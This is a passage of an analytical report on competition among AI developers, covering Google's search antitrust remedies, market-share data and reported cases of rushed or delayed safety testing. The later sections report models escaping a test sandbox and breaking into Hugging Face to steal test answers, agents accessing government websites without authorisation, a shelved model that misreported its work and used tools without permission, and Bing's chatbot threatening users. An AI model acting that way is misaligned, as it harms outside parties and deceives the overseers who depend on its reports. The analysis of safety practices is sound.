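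The evidence that chatbots threatened Google's search business was mixed. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Apple receives a share of Google's search revenue, so it had a reason to argue that competition was already working. Google's own tracking showed that its Gemini app was not taking many queries from its search engine. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's results, had increased Google's American searches by 1.5% to 2%. People rarely used chatbots to find a particular website or to shop, although every company expected shopping through chatbots to grow.

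The court concluded that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines but might still transform the market. In sharp contrast to its account of search, it described AI companies as constantly overtaking one another. A Google witness testified that no model ever gains a significant lead. Google had an interest in saying so, but the claim broadly fits the small gaps in the public rankings.

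In September 2025, the court decided on remedies that will last six years:

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome, Assistant and Gemini app | Ordered |
| Share some search index and user data with qualified competitors | Ordered, in a narrower form |
| Supply competitors with search results and adverts | Ordered, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
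| Sell the Chrome browser | Rejected |
| Stop paying for default placement | Rejected |
| Show users a choice of search engines | Rejected |

Google can therefore still pay to be the default, but it cannot prevent a phone maker from also offering a competing search engine or AI product. It also cannot make payments depend on the phone maker keeping Google's products in place for more than a year. The court applied these limits to the Gemini app because Google had already begun signing distribution agreements for it, including one with Samsung.

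Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) credits AI for the mild outcome. AI did influence the court, but the court also reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal restraints, and that banning payments would seriously harm the companies that receive them. Critics doubt that the AI threat is as strong as the court thought. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that no AI rival has a customer base close to Google's, and that Google is adding AI to every product those customers use.

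If the experiment's findings hold, the remedies will do little for Bing, since they rely on shared data and leave most people's first experience of search unchanged. They may do more for AI companies, which use search results to keep their chatbots' answers accurate and current. Google had refused OpenAI's request for access to its search results.

Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states want Google banned from paying to be the default search engine, saying it is otherwise "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the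 whole verdict overturned, arguing that winning customers on merit never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to impose special rules on the company. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but not the Gemini assistant, even though a user could ask AI Mode and Gemini the same question. The regulator said it would keep Gemini's exclusion under review. The American remedies, by contrast, restrict contracts for both AI Mode and Gemini.

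### How much searching has moved to ChatGPT

On November 2, 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" was about one fifth of Google's query volume. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's*, reports that Fry defined a search as basically anything for which people would once have used a traditional search engine. Fry did not give a figure for Google or specify the period or region he was comparing. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, reports that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. ChatGPT often searches the web without being asked to, so this count may include questions that nobody would have typed into Google.

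Other estimates are mostly lower, partly because they are older and partly because they define a search differently:

| Estimate | ChatGPT's volume compared with Google's |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | About 20% |
| Ahrefs, February 2026 | 12% |
| seoClarity, as Ehsan reports | 7.5% |
| Fishkin, using 2025 figures | 0.5% |

Estimates of ChatGPT's search volume relative to Google's can vary several-fold depending on which prompts count as searches. Ahrefs' *ChatGPT Has 12 Percent of Google's Search Volume* compares 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in July 2025 with 13.7 billion Google searches a day. If every prompt counts as a search, ChatGPT's volume is 18% of Google's. Research that Ahrefs cites found that 52% of prompts asked for information, advice or similar, which would give 9%, and that 24% were purely searches, which would give 4%. Search Engine Land's *Google is still 210x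 bigger than ChatGPT in search* reports Fishkin's figure of 66 million search-like prompts a day, under 3% of all prompts.

OpenAI's claim is possible but implies rapid growth. One fifth of 13.7 billion is 2.7 billion search-like queries a day, more than ChatGPT's total daily prompts in July 2025. If Google's volume has also grown since then, the number would have to be even higher.

ChatGPT has won a large volume of searches without yet displacing Google, and much of this activity seems to be additional to Google's. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated that combined use of search engines and chatbot search was 26% higher worldwide in 2025 than in 2024, and that use of Google had not fallen. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the number of Google queries was growing faster than at any time in the previous five years.

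### AI Mode and Google's revenue

Google's distribution helped it respond. It made AI Mode part of its main search service in May 2026, and more than a billion people began using it almost immediately, according to *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026). By Google's own estimates, AI Mode queries were doubling every quarter. AI Mode runs on Google's smaller Flash models, which cost far less to operate than its most capable ones. Google could reach these users without the best model because they were already using its search box. The user count is therefore weak evidence that people prefer AI Mode to ChatGPT, since they can end up in AI Mode without choosing it.

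AI Mode earns less per query than ordinary search, as Google's chief business officer acknowledged in October. Ehsan reports that Google's revenue from search and related services was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. It had grown by 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Google is replacing a more profitable product with a less profitable one. The replacement effect would normally discourage this, but Google might lose those users to ChatGPT if it held back. Alphabet, its parent company, lost over 12% of its market value the day after it published these results. Battelle, who had called Google's strategy a success in September, wrote on October 30 that its core business was "showing vulnerability" (Battelle 2026).

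Advertising revenue has moved much less than queries have. Fry said OpenAI's advertising business had reached an annual rate of more than $1 billion within 200 days. Google's search business was earning about $250 billion a year, so ChatGPT's advertising brings in around 0.4% as much, even if ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT subscriptions, and its advertising is new, so the gap may narrow.

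Google put AI answers into its main results only in 2024, more than a year after Bing, and does not seem to have lost many users by waiting. An incumbent with this much distribution can test for some extra weeks without losing many users. A challenger has more reason to hurry, because it may need to win users before the incumbent offers them something similar by default.

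## Usage and revenue data from chat assistants and business customers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI assistants were a new category with no incumbent, although Google already dominated search. OpenAI had only a few hundred employees at the time. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google opened its own chatbot, now called Gemini, to the public that March.

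Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but let only limited groups try it. OpenAI probably had the most capable public model in 2022, but the models it sold to programmers had attracted far fewer users than ChatGPT, so the free chat interface seems to have mattered more than the model's capability. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that business adoption of AI jumped after ChatGPT's launch and that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026.

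Four years after its launch, ChatGPT still has more users than any other assistant. Its share has fallen, but estimates of the drop vary with what analysts count.

### What the market shares count

Sensor Tower (2026) counts the people who use each assistant through its app or website. Similarweb counts website traffic but not app use (林, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, 2026). Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) counts the people who use the seven largest chatbot apps on a given day.

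| Measure, worldwide | Date in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower: users of apps and websites | End of May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Similarweb: website traffic | October | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Apptopia: daily app users | February | 57% | 25% | Not given |

Sensor Tower's market shares correspond to 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Dividing each number by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in all three cases, so the total seems to be the sum of every assistant's users, with a person who uses two assistants counted twice. If 100 million ChatGPT users also began to use Claude, ChatGPT's share would fall by about two percentage points even though it had lost no users.

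ChatGPT's lead is larger in time spent than in number of users. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts average monthly use at about 215 minutes per person for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. ChatGPT has 55% of the three assistants' users by Sensor Tower's count and, if these averages apply to all of those users, 71% of the time people spend on the three. Graphite's estimate of sessions also gives ChatGPT a much larger share than counts of users do.

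The companies' own figures are hard to compare. Google announced in August that Gemini had passed a billion monthly users, a count that includes anyone who opened it once that month. OpenAI said ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users in July, which is better evidence of regular use. Similarweb's figures miss much of Gemini's use on Android phones, and Google's total excludes AI Mode in its search engine. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* acknowledges that the apparent leader depends on the measure.

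By all these measures, rivals gained on ChatGPT quickly. ChatGPT's share of web traffic fell from 76.4% to 52.7% in the year to May 26, 2026, according to PPC Land. Over roughly the same period, Gemini's share rose from 7.3% to 26.7% and Claude's from 1.4% to nearly 8%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. Gemini's share then fell a few points by October, while ChatGPT's recovered slightly and Claude's kept growing.

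ChatGPT's visits could grow even as its share fell, because the market was growing. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports that average monthly visits to generative AI sites rose 70% in a year. At that rate, ChatGPT would have had about 17% more visits despite its smaller share. In December 2025, however, its web traffic fell 5.6% while Gemini's rose 28%, according to Fortune (2026). By February, its app had also lost daily users for three months in a row.

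### How Anthropic passed OpenAI

Anthropic overtook OpenAI among paying businesses in April 2026. The evidence comes from Ramp, which handles expenses for more than 85,000 American businesses and reports the share that pay each AI company by card or invoice:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

In January, few businesses seemed to be switching between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that about 4% of each company's customers cancelled per month, and that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. The share of businesses paying both had risen from 8% to 16% in a year. Ramp concluded that Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding it as a second provider.

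Customers can change how much they use each product even when cancellation rates are stable. A firm can keep a few ChatGPT subscriptions while its engineers move most of their work to Claude, and Ramp would still count it as a customer of both. A 4% monthly cancellation rate also does not suggest great loyalty, since about 39% of customers would cancel within a year if it stayed constant.

By April, OpenAI was losing more customers than it gained, but many businesses still paid both companies. The two companies' shares added up to 66.7%, although only 50.6% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 16.1% paid both. Ramp had suggested that businesses might try two providers and then settle on one, but that had apparently not happened yet.

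Ramp's index gives a firm with one subscription the same weight as a firm that spends millions, so it can't show which developer earns more. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Revenue at both companies was growing by about 50% per quarter, which implies that Anthropic was already ahead in the second quarter, with roughly $11 billion to OpenAI's $7 billion.

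The gap looks smaller in run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic a run rate of $81 billion in November and says OpenAI is heading for about $70 billion. OpenAI may have grown faster in the autumn, or the figures may refer to different dates.

Accounting can also affect the comparison. Both developers sell partly through cloud platforms such as Microsoft's. If a customer pays a platform $100 and the platform keeps $20, the developer might report either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost or only $80 of revenue. Pejic notes that the two companies' accounts differ. Anthropic's lead is much more secure in third-quarter revenue than in run rate, because adjustments would have to remove 41% of the quarterly revenue to eliminate it, but only 14% of the run rate.

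Anthropic is further ahead in selling companies direct access to models for use in their own software. Pejic cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55% of this spending, almost twice OpenAI's share. The estimate leaves out much of Google's business because Google bundles AI into its office software and cloud services.

Growth has become less certain since the summer. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by Ramp's heaviest AI users peaked in July and that Anthropic's growth in dollars stalled. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending reached a new peak in October but was only 1.65% higher than in September.

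### Who uses a new model, and what they leave

Ramp's figures show which companies a business pays, but not which models it uses. Economists have studied model use with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one interface. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Its users can easily switch models, so they should move to better ones sooner than most of the market.

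*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025. After each of three major releases, use of the new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks. Customers who moved to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly came from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and use of rival models barely changed. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, grew quickly without visibly reducing use of any model Fradkin compared it with.

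*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that replaced this preliminary one, extended the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Claude 4 Sonnet again displaced mainly the previous Sonnet. On Azure, the share of firms using each of the two most popular older models fell steeply as soon as OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared. The study had no comparison group without access to the new models, so other events at the same time could explain some of these changes.

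This pattern means a developer loses less revenue by testing a new model for longer. If most of the new model's early users would switch from the developer's previous model, they will probably keep paying for the previous one during another four weeks of tests. The developer loses more when the new model would attract new customers, or when a rival can release first and win them.

The lead on OpenRouter also moved between companies. Anthropic reached 50% of tokens in early 2025, Google passed 40% around the middle of the year, and xAI gained a large share from late August. None of the ten models that handled about 60% of usage in December 2025 existed in February. But a falling share again did not always mean falling usage. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, usage of the other leading models continued on its previous trend.

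Estimates of multihoming, or using more than one model, differ because they measure different things. Fradkin found that four popular apps each used a mix of models, but an app has many users, each of whom may stick to one model. On Azure, the share of firms using several models in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms gave one model more than 90% of their use, so many customers try a second model without relying on it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month. These figures count models rather than companies, so a firm that uses two OpenAI models counts as multihoming.

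In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month. People who started using these models later left sooner. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no such loyal early group. Some DeepSeek users left and later returned, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

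Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. They argue that customers stay with the first model that solves their problem because they build software and working habits around it. If so, a developer that releases a month late could permanently lose some valuable users.

The retention data do not establish this, however. Early users may be more enthusiastic, and later ones arrive shortly before a newer model replaces the one they chose. The study also tracks each model separately, so a person who moves from Claude 4 to Claude 4.5 counts as lost even though Anthropic keeps the customer.

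### Whether a capability lead predicts a gain in customers

If better models won customers quickly, companies should gain users or revenue soon after they take first place in capability. The table compares six gains with Epoch AI's index of publicly available models:

| Gain | Company | First place on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenRouter's tokens, early 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| 3.6 more points among Ramp's businesses, March 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, then Google late in the month |
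| Large share of OpenRouter, from late August 2025 | xAI | OpenAI |
| 28% more web traffic, December 2025 | Google | Google, then OpenAI from mid-month |
| More daily app downloads than ChatGPT, early March 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| First place among Ramp's businesses, April 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Only Google's gain coincided with a lead on the index, and only loosely. Gemini's share of daily app users was already growing before Google took first place in November 2025, and its share of web traffic kept growing after OpenAI regained the lead. Anthropic may also have been ahead in April with Claude Mythos Preview, but few of Ramp's business customers could have bought that model because access was restricted.

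A longer comparison gives a similar result. ChatGPT's share of web traffic fell by almost 24 percentage points in a year when OpenAI held first place for all but 23 days. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that OpenAI's adoption among Ramp's businesses rose only 0.3 percentage points in the year to April 2026.

Capability may still matter despite these comparisons. The six gains all attracted attention, so they are not a random sample, and OpenAI might have lost even more customers without the best model. Most leads were also too small for an ordinary user to notice. At the end of 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models have nearly the same index score and the same list price, but Anthropic earns more.

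A model's capability at a particular job may predict demand better than its general score. Programmers on OpenRouter moved to Claude 3.7, 4 and 4.5 soon after each was released. Anthropic's adoption among Ramp's business customers jumped in March 2025, after the release of Claude 3.7, which was strong at coding but never led the general index.

Even a coding test can be a poor guide to which model customers use. On a test that Fradkin cites, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9%, compared with 60.4% for Claude 3.7 in its non-reasoning mode. Gemini was also cheaper, but it remained second to Claude in the two coding apps Fradkin studied. Customers may value qualities that the tests don't measure, or the apps may work better with Claude.

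Large advances may matter more for the size of the whole market. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* notes that a rapid rise in adoption in 2025 coincided with a big improvement in models, and that adoption stopped growing in November once the effect had faded.

### Other reasons why customers move

Distribution is a good explanation for much of Gemini's growth, since Google builds Gemini into Android phones, the Chrome browser, its office software and search. Gemini's many users and shorter average use fit this explanation. But distribution cannot explain Claude's growth, because Anthropic has no comparable way to reach consumers. It also doesn't explain why Gemini's share of web traffic fell after May, since Google still had Android and Chrome.

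Price affects the choice between suppliers of the same model much more than the choice between models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a supplier sells about 11% more of an open-weight model when it cuts the price by 10%. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that those priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. The second figure is a simple correlation and probably understates the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more.

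Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence, but handled only a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible effect of cheaper Chinese models on OpenAI's or Anthropic's adoption. Very low prices can still win customers when the product suits them. Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in a popular coding app, won its large share within a week of launch. Kharazian's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) reports that cheaper models were also holding down total spending on AI by October 2026.

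Coding probably explains much of Anthropic's revenue. Programming and technology accounted for over 80% of Claude's use on OpenRouter, and programmers use many tokens and will pay for better models. Anthropic could lose this business, though. When it took the lead in April, Ramp warned that Claude had suffered outages and usage limits, that OpenAI's coding tool Codex did the same tasks more cheaply, and that switching between them cost almost nothing.

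Memory and habit could help ChatGPT keep its users, because an assistant that remembers earlier conversations is harder to replace, but there is little direct evidence of this. In one table, Similarweb (2026) partly credits a memory feature for ChatGPT's strongest month of 2025. But the same table attributes DeepSeek's growth in February 2025 to DeepSeek V4, which came out more than a year later, so its explanations are weak evidence. ChatGPT's long average use could reflect habit, but it could also reflect people's preference for it.

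A company's conduct can also lead customers to switch assistants. In March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one, weekly US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose to about three times their average. Huang reports that many of those users appeared to switch to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT then regained the lead, but by a much smaller margin than before. The dispute was about military work, so it does not show how customers would react to news that a company had cut its safety testing.

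## Reported cases of safety testing shortened or extended under competition

Newspapers have reported several cases of AI developers rushing their safety checks while a rival was gaining ground. Since April 2026, developers have also announced that they were holding models back. Most cases of both kinds involve OpenAI, so they are better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry.

### Bing and Bard

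ChatGPT's success led Microsoft and Google to release chatbots quickly. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022. Google announced Bard, the chatbot it now calls Gemini, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft launched its new Bing the next day. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

Bing's chatbot soon insulted and threatened users, insisted that the year was still 2022, and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The company said that long conversations could confuse the model, and that it had not fully expected people to use Bing for entertainment.

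Microsoft deliberately did part of its testing in public. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios that month that a company cannot perfect a product in a lab and has to try it out on people. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* contrasts his remark with a more cautious approach. Some faults do appear only when many people use a product for a long time, but Microsoft had already tested the chatbot on a small group of users, and in November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that it was rude. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told The New York Times that Microsoft had run an early trial in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, a claim Microsoft at first disputed.

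In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard had called it "a pathological liar" and found some of its scuba diving advice potentially deadly. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. According to Bloomberg, reviewers concluded that Bard was not ready, and Jen Gennai, who led the review team, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch with warnings and stronger safeguards. If Bloomberg's account is right, Google launched Bard despite real problems found in testing, a kind of haste that would not show up in the number of days spent on testing.

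### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous sources, that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

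According to Windows Central, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the schedule had been "squeezed" and OpenAI was rethinking its approach. OpenAI published its full safety account of the model in August, almost three months after the launch.

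A White House spokeswoman said President Biden expected companies to keep their voluntary commitments on independent testing, but the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* notes that only the companies could ensure that they did.

The link to competition is an inference from the dates. OpenAI already had the highest-scoring public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it did not need GPT-4o to catch up. It may have wanted to draw attention away from Google's conference. That is a weaker motive than fear of falling behind, but it was apparently enough for OpenAI to set the launch date before the tests were done.

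### Days instead of months in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models, and that testing had become less thorough, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months to assess GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless". The article names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of.

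OpenAI told the Financial Times that more efficient evaluation, including automated tests, had shortened the process. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. METR, an outside evaluator, complained on the record about its access to OpenAI's o3, which was released five days after the story appeared. It said it had tested the model in a relatively short time and only with simple supporting software.

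Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place on Epoch AI's index less than three weeks before the story, and o3 regained it for OpenAI. Of the reported cases, this one most closely matches the basic fear about sudden leads, which is that a rival moves ahead and the follower shortens its testing. But the eight people described a change that had developed over several releases, so Google's lead in March cannot have caused all of it.

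The comparison with GPT-4 also overstates the drop in testing time. OpenAI has said it spent the six months after training GPT-4 making the model safer as well as testing it, whereas the 2025 figures cover testing alone. Members of the public were already using GPT-4 before those six months ended, through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened people about four weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name.

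Better tools can shorten testing without weakening it. Twenty people who each try 25 harmful requests a day would need 20 working days to get through 10,000, which a program can send in an afternoon. Automation helps much less when nobody knows what to look for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. OpenAI lost little if it used automation to repeat known tests faster and kept the months of open-ended searching. But if it cut the searching, a model could pass every test on its list and still have dangerous abilities that nobody had found. The published accounts suggest that OpenAI cut the searching, but they don't establish it.

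### Late documents and a "code red"

In 2025, several developers also published safety documents only after releasing a model, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short description of the model and its tests, three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published a model card in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities before its release.

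A company that hasn't published a safety report may still have tested its model thoroughly and just be slow to write up the results, while a long report may describe superficial tests. But when the report comes out after launch, outsiders can't object to weak testing until people are already using the model. Publishing late also saves a developer time without shortening the tests, so competition may lead developers to delay disclosure before it leads them to test less carefully.

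Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 produced the clearest reaction to a rival's lead. At the start of December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought forward the release of GPT-5.2, which had been planned for later in December. OpenAI released it on December 11 and regained first place on the index. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives had refused some employees' request for more time to improve the model.

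Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, replied that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months. She said the code red had brought more resources to ChatGPT, which helped, but was not the reason for releasing the model that week. Even if The Verge was right, OpenAI moved the release up by three weeks at most. The reports concern the model's quality and launch date, and none describes a safety test that OpenAI shortened or skipped. The episode is good evidence that a rival's lead changes a developer's priorities, but weak evidence that it affects safety testing.

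### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at breaking into software. Those organisations could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI had the best public model overall, but Mythos was well ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic was probably not behind at the time.

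The restriction cost Anthropic some sales, though perhaps not many. It overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers that same month while selling them weaker models, and in June it offered everyone a model of the same class with added safeguards. Claude had outages and usage limits that spring, so Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to sell Mythos widely anyway. The decision limited who could use the model, which is a different precaution from testing it for longer.

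### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI paused new training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards after its models broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, Fortune (2026) reported in September. OpenAI had disclosed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a locked-down test environment. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal answers to a test. OpenAI did not notice the break-in for a week, according to Fortune (2026). Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development.

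The next delay began on August 7. OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model, so it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones, and that a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

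OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, so a job that needs 1,000 chips to run the model needs roughly 200 more to monitor it. Unlike a two-week pause, which delays a developer once, monitoring slows every later project unless the developer buys more chips. A rival without such monitoring can use that computing power to train or serve models.

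OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got it first, with subscribers to follow within days. OpenAI kept its strongest hacking features restricted and had also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation" that a model must pass before staff can use it. The company still faced competition. It said Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes it as striving to regain the initiative.

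### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model wrote better than its predecessors and could complete more hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Zeff, 2026; Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

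OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished and more capable model while Anthropic was close behind is the strongest case of restraint. According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

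Still, OpenAI had less to lose than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and was at or near the top of the rankings. Many GPT-6.1 customers would probably have switched from GPT-6, as happened with earlier upgrades on OpenRouter. OpenAI was also short of computing power, so it could hardly have served a rush of new customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra.

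The two faults also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a company that pays an AI agent to do its accounts will not want one that misreports its work or uses tools it was told to leave alone. The decision therefore does not show what OpenAI would do about a danger its customers would never notice, such as a small increase in the risk that someone uses the model to make a weapon.

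In November, after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It has also said that its training pause hurt it competitively and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both statements are plausible, but OpenAI was arguing for common rules at the time, which gave it a reason to emphasise the harm.

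### Whether the cautious developers were ahead

Epoch AI's index roughly shows where each developer stood when it made these decisions. It does not cover Bing and Bard, which came before GPT-4's public release.

| Decision | Developer's position |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests in one week, May 2024 | OpenAI first |
| Shorter tests, as reported in April 2025 | OpenAI briefly behind Google |
| "Code red", December 2025 | OpenAI behind Google |
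| Mythos restricted, April 2026 | Anthropic close behind, or ahead if Mythos counts |
| Astra slowed, August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic nearly level |
| GPT-6.1 Astra dropped, September 2026 | OpenAI level or slightly ahead |

The developers that held models back were all at or near the top, while two of the three cases of rushed testing involved a developer that had just lost first place. This is consistent with followers taking less care, but there were only six decisions by two companies, and GPT-4o is an exception. The gaps were also small. OpenAI was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, too little to explain why it would give up a whole model.

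The increase in danger explains more. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI was testing for disasters that its models had never come close to causing. By August 2026, its models had broken into another company. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms that release too early when the risk is moderate will both wait when it is higher, even though they still compete.

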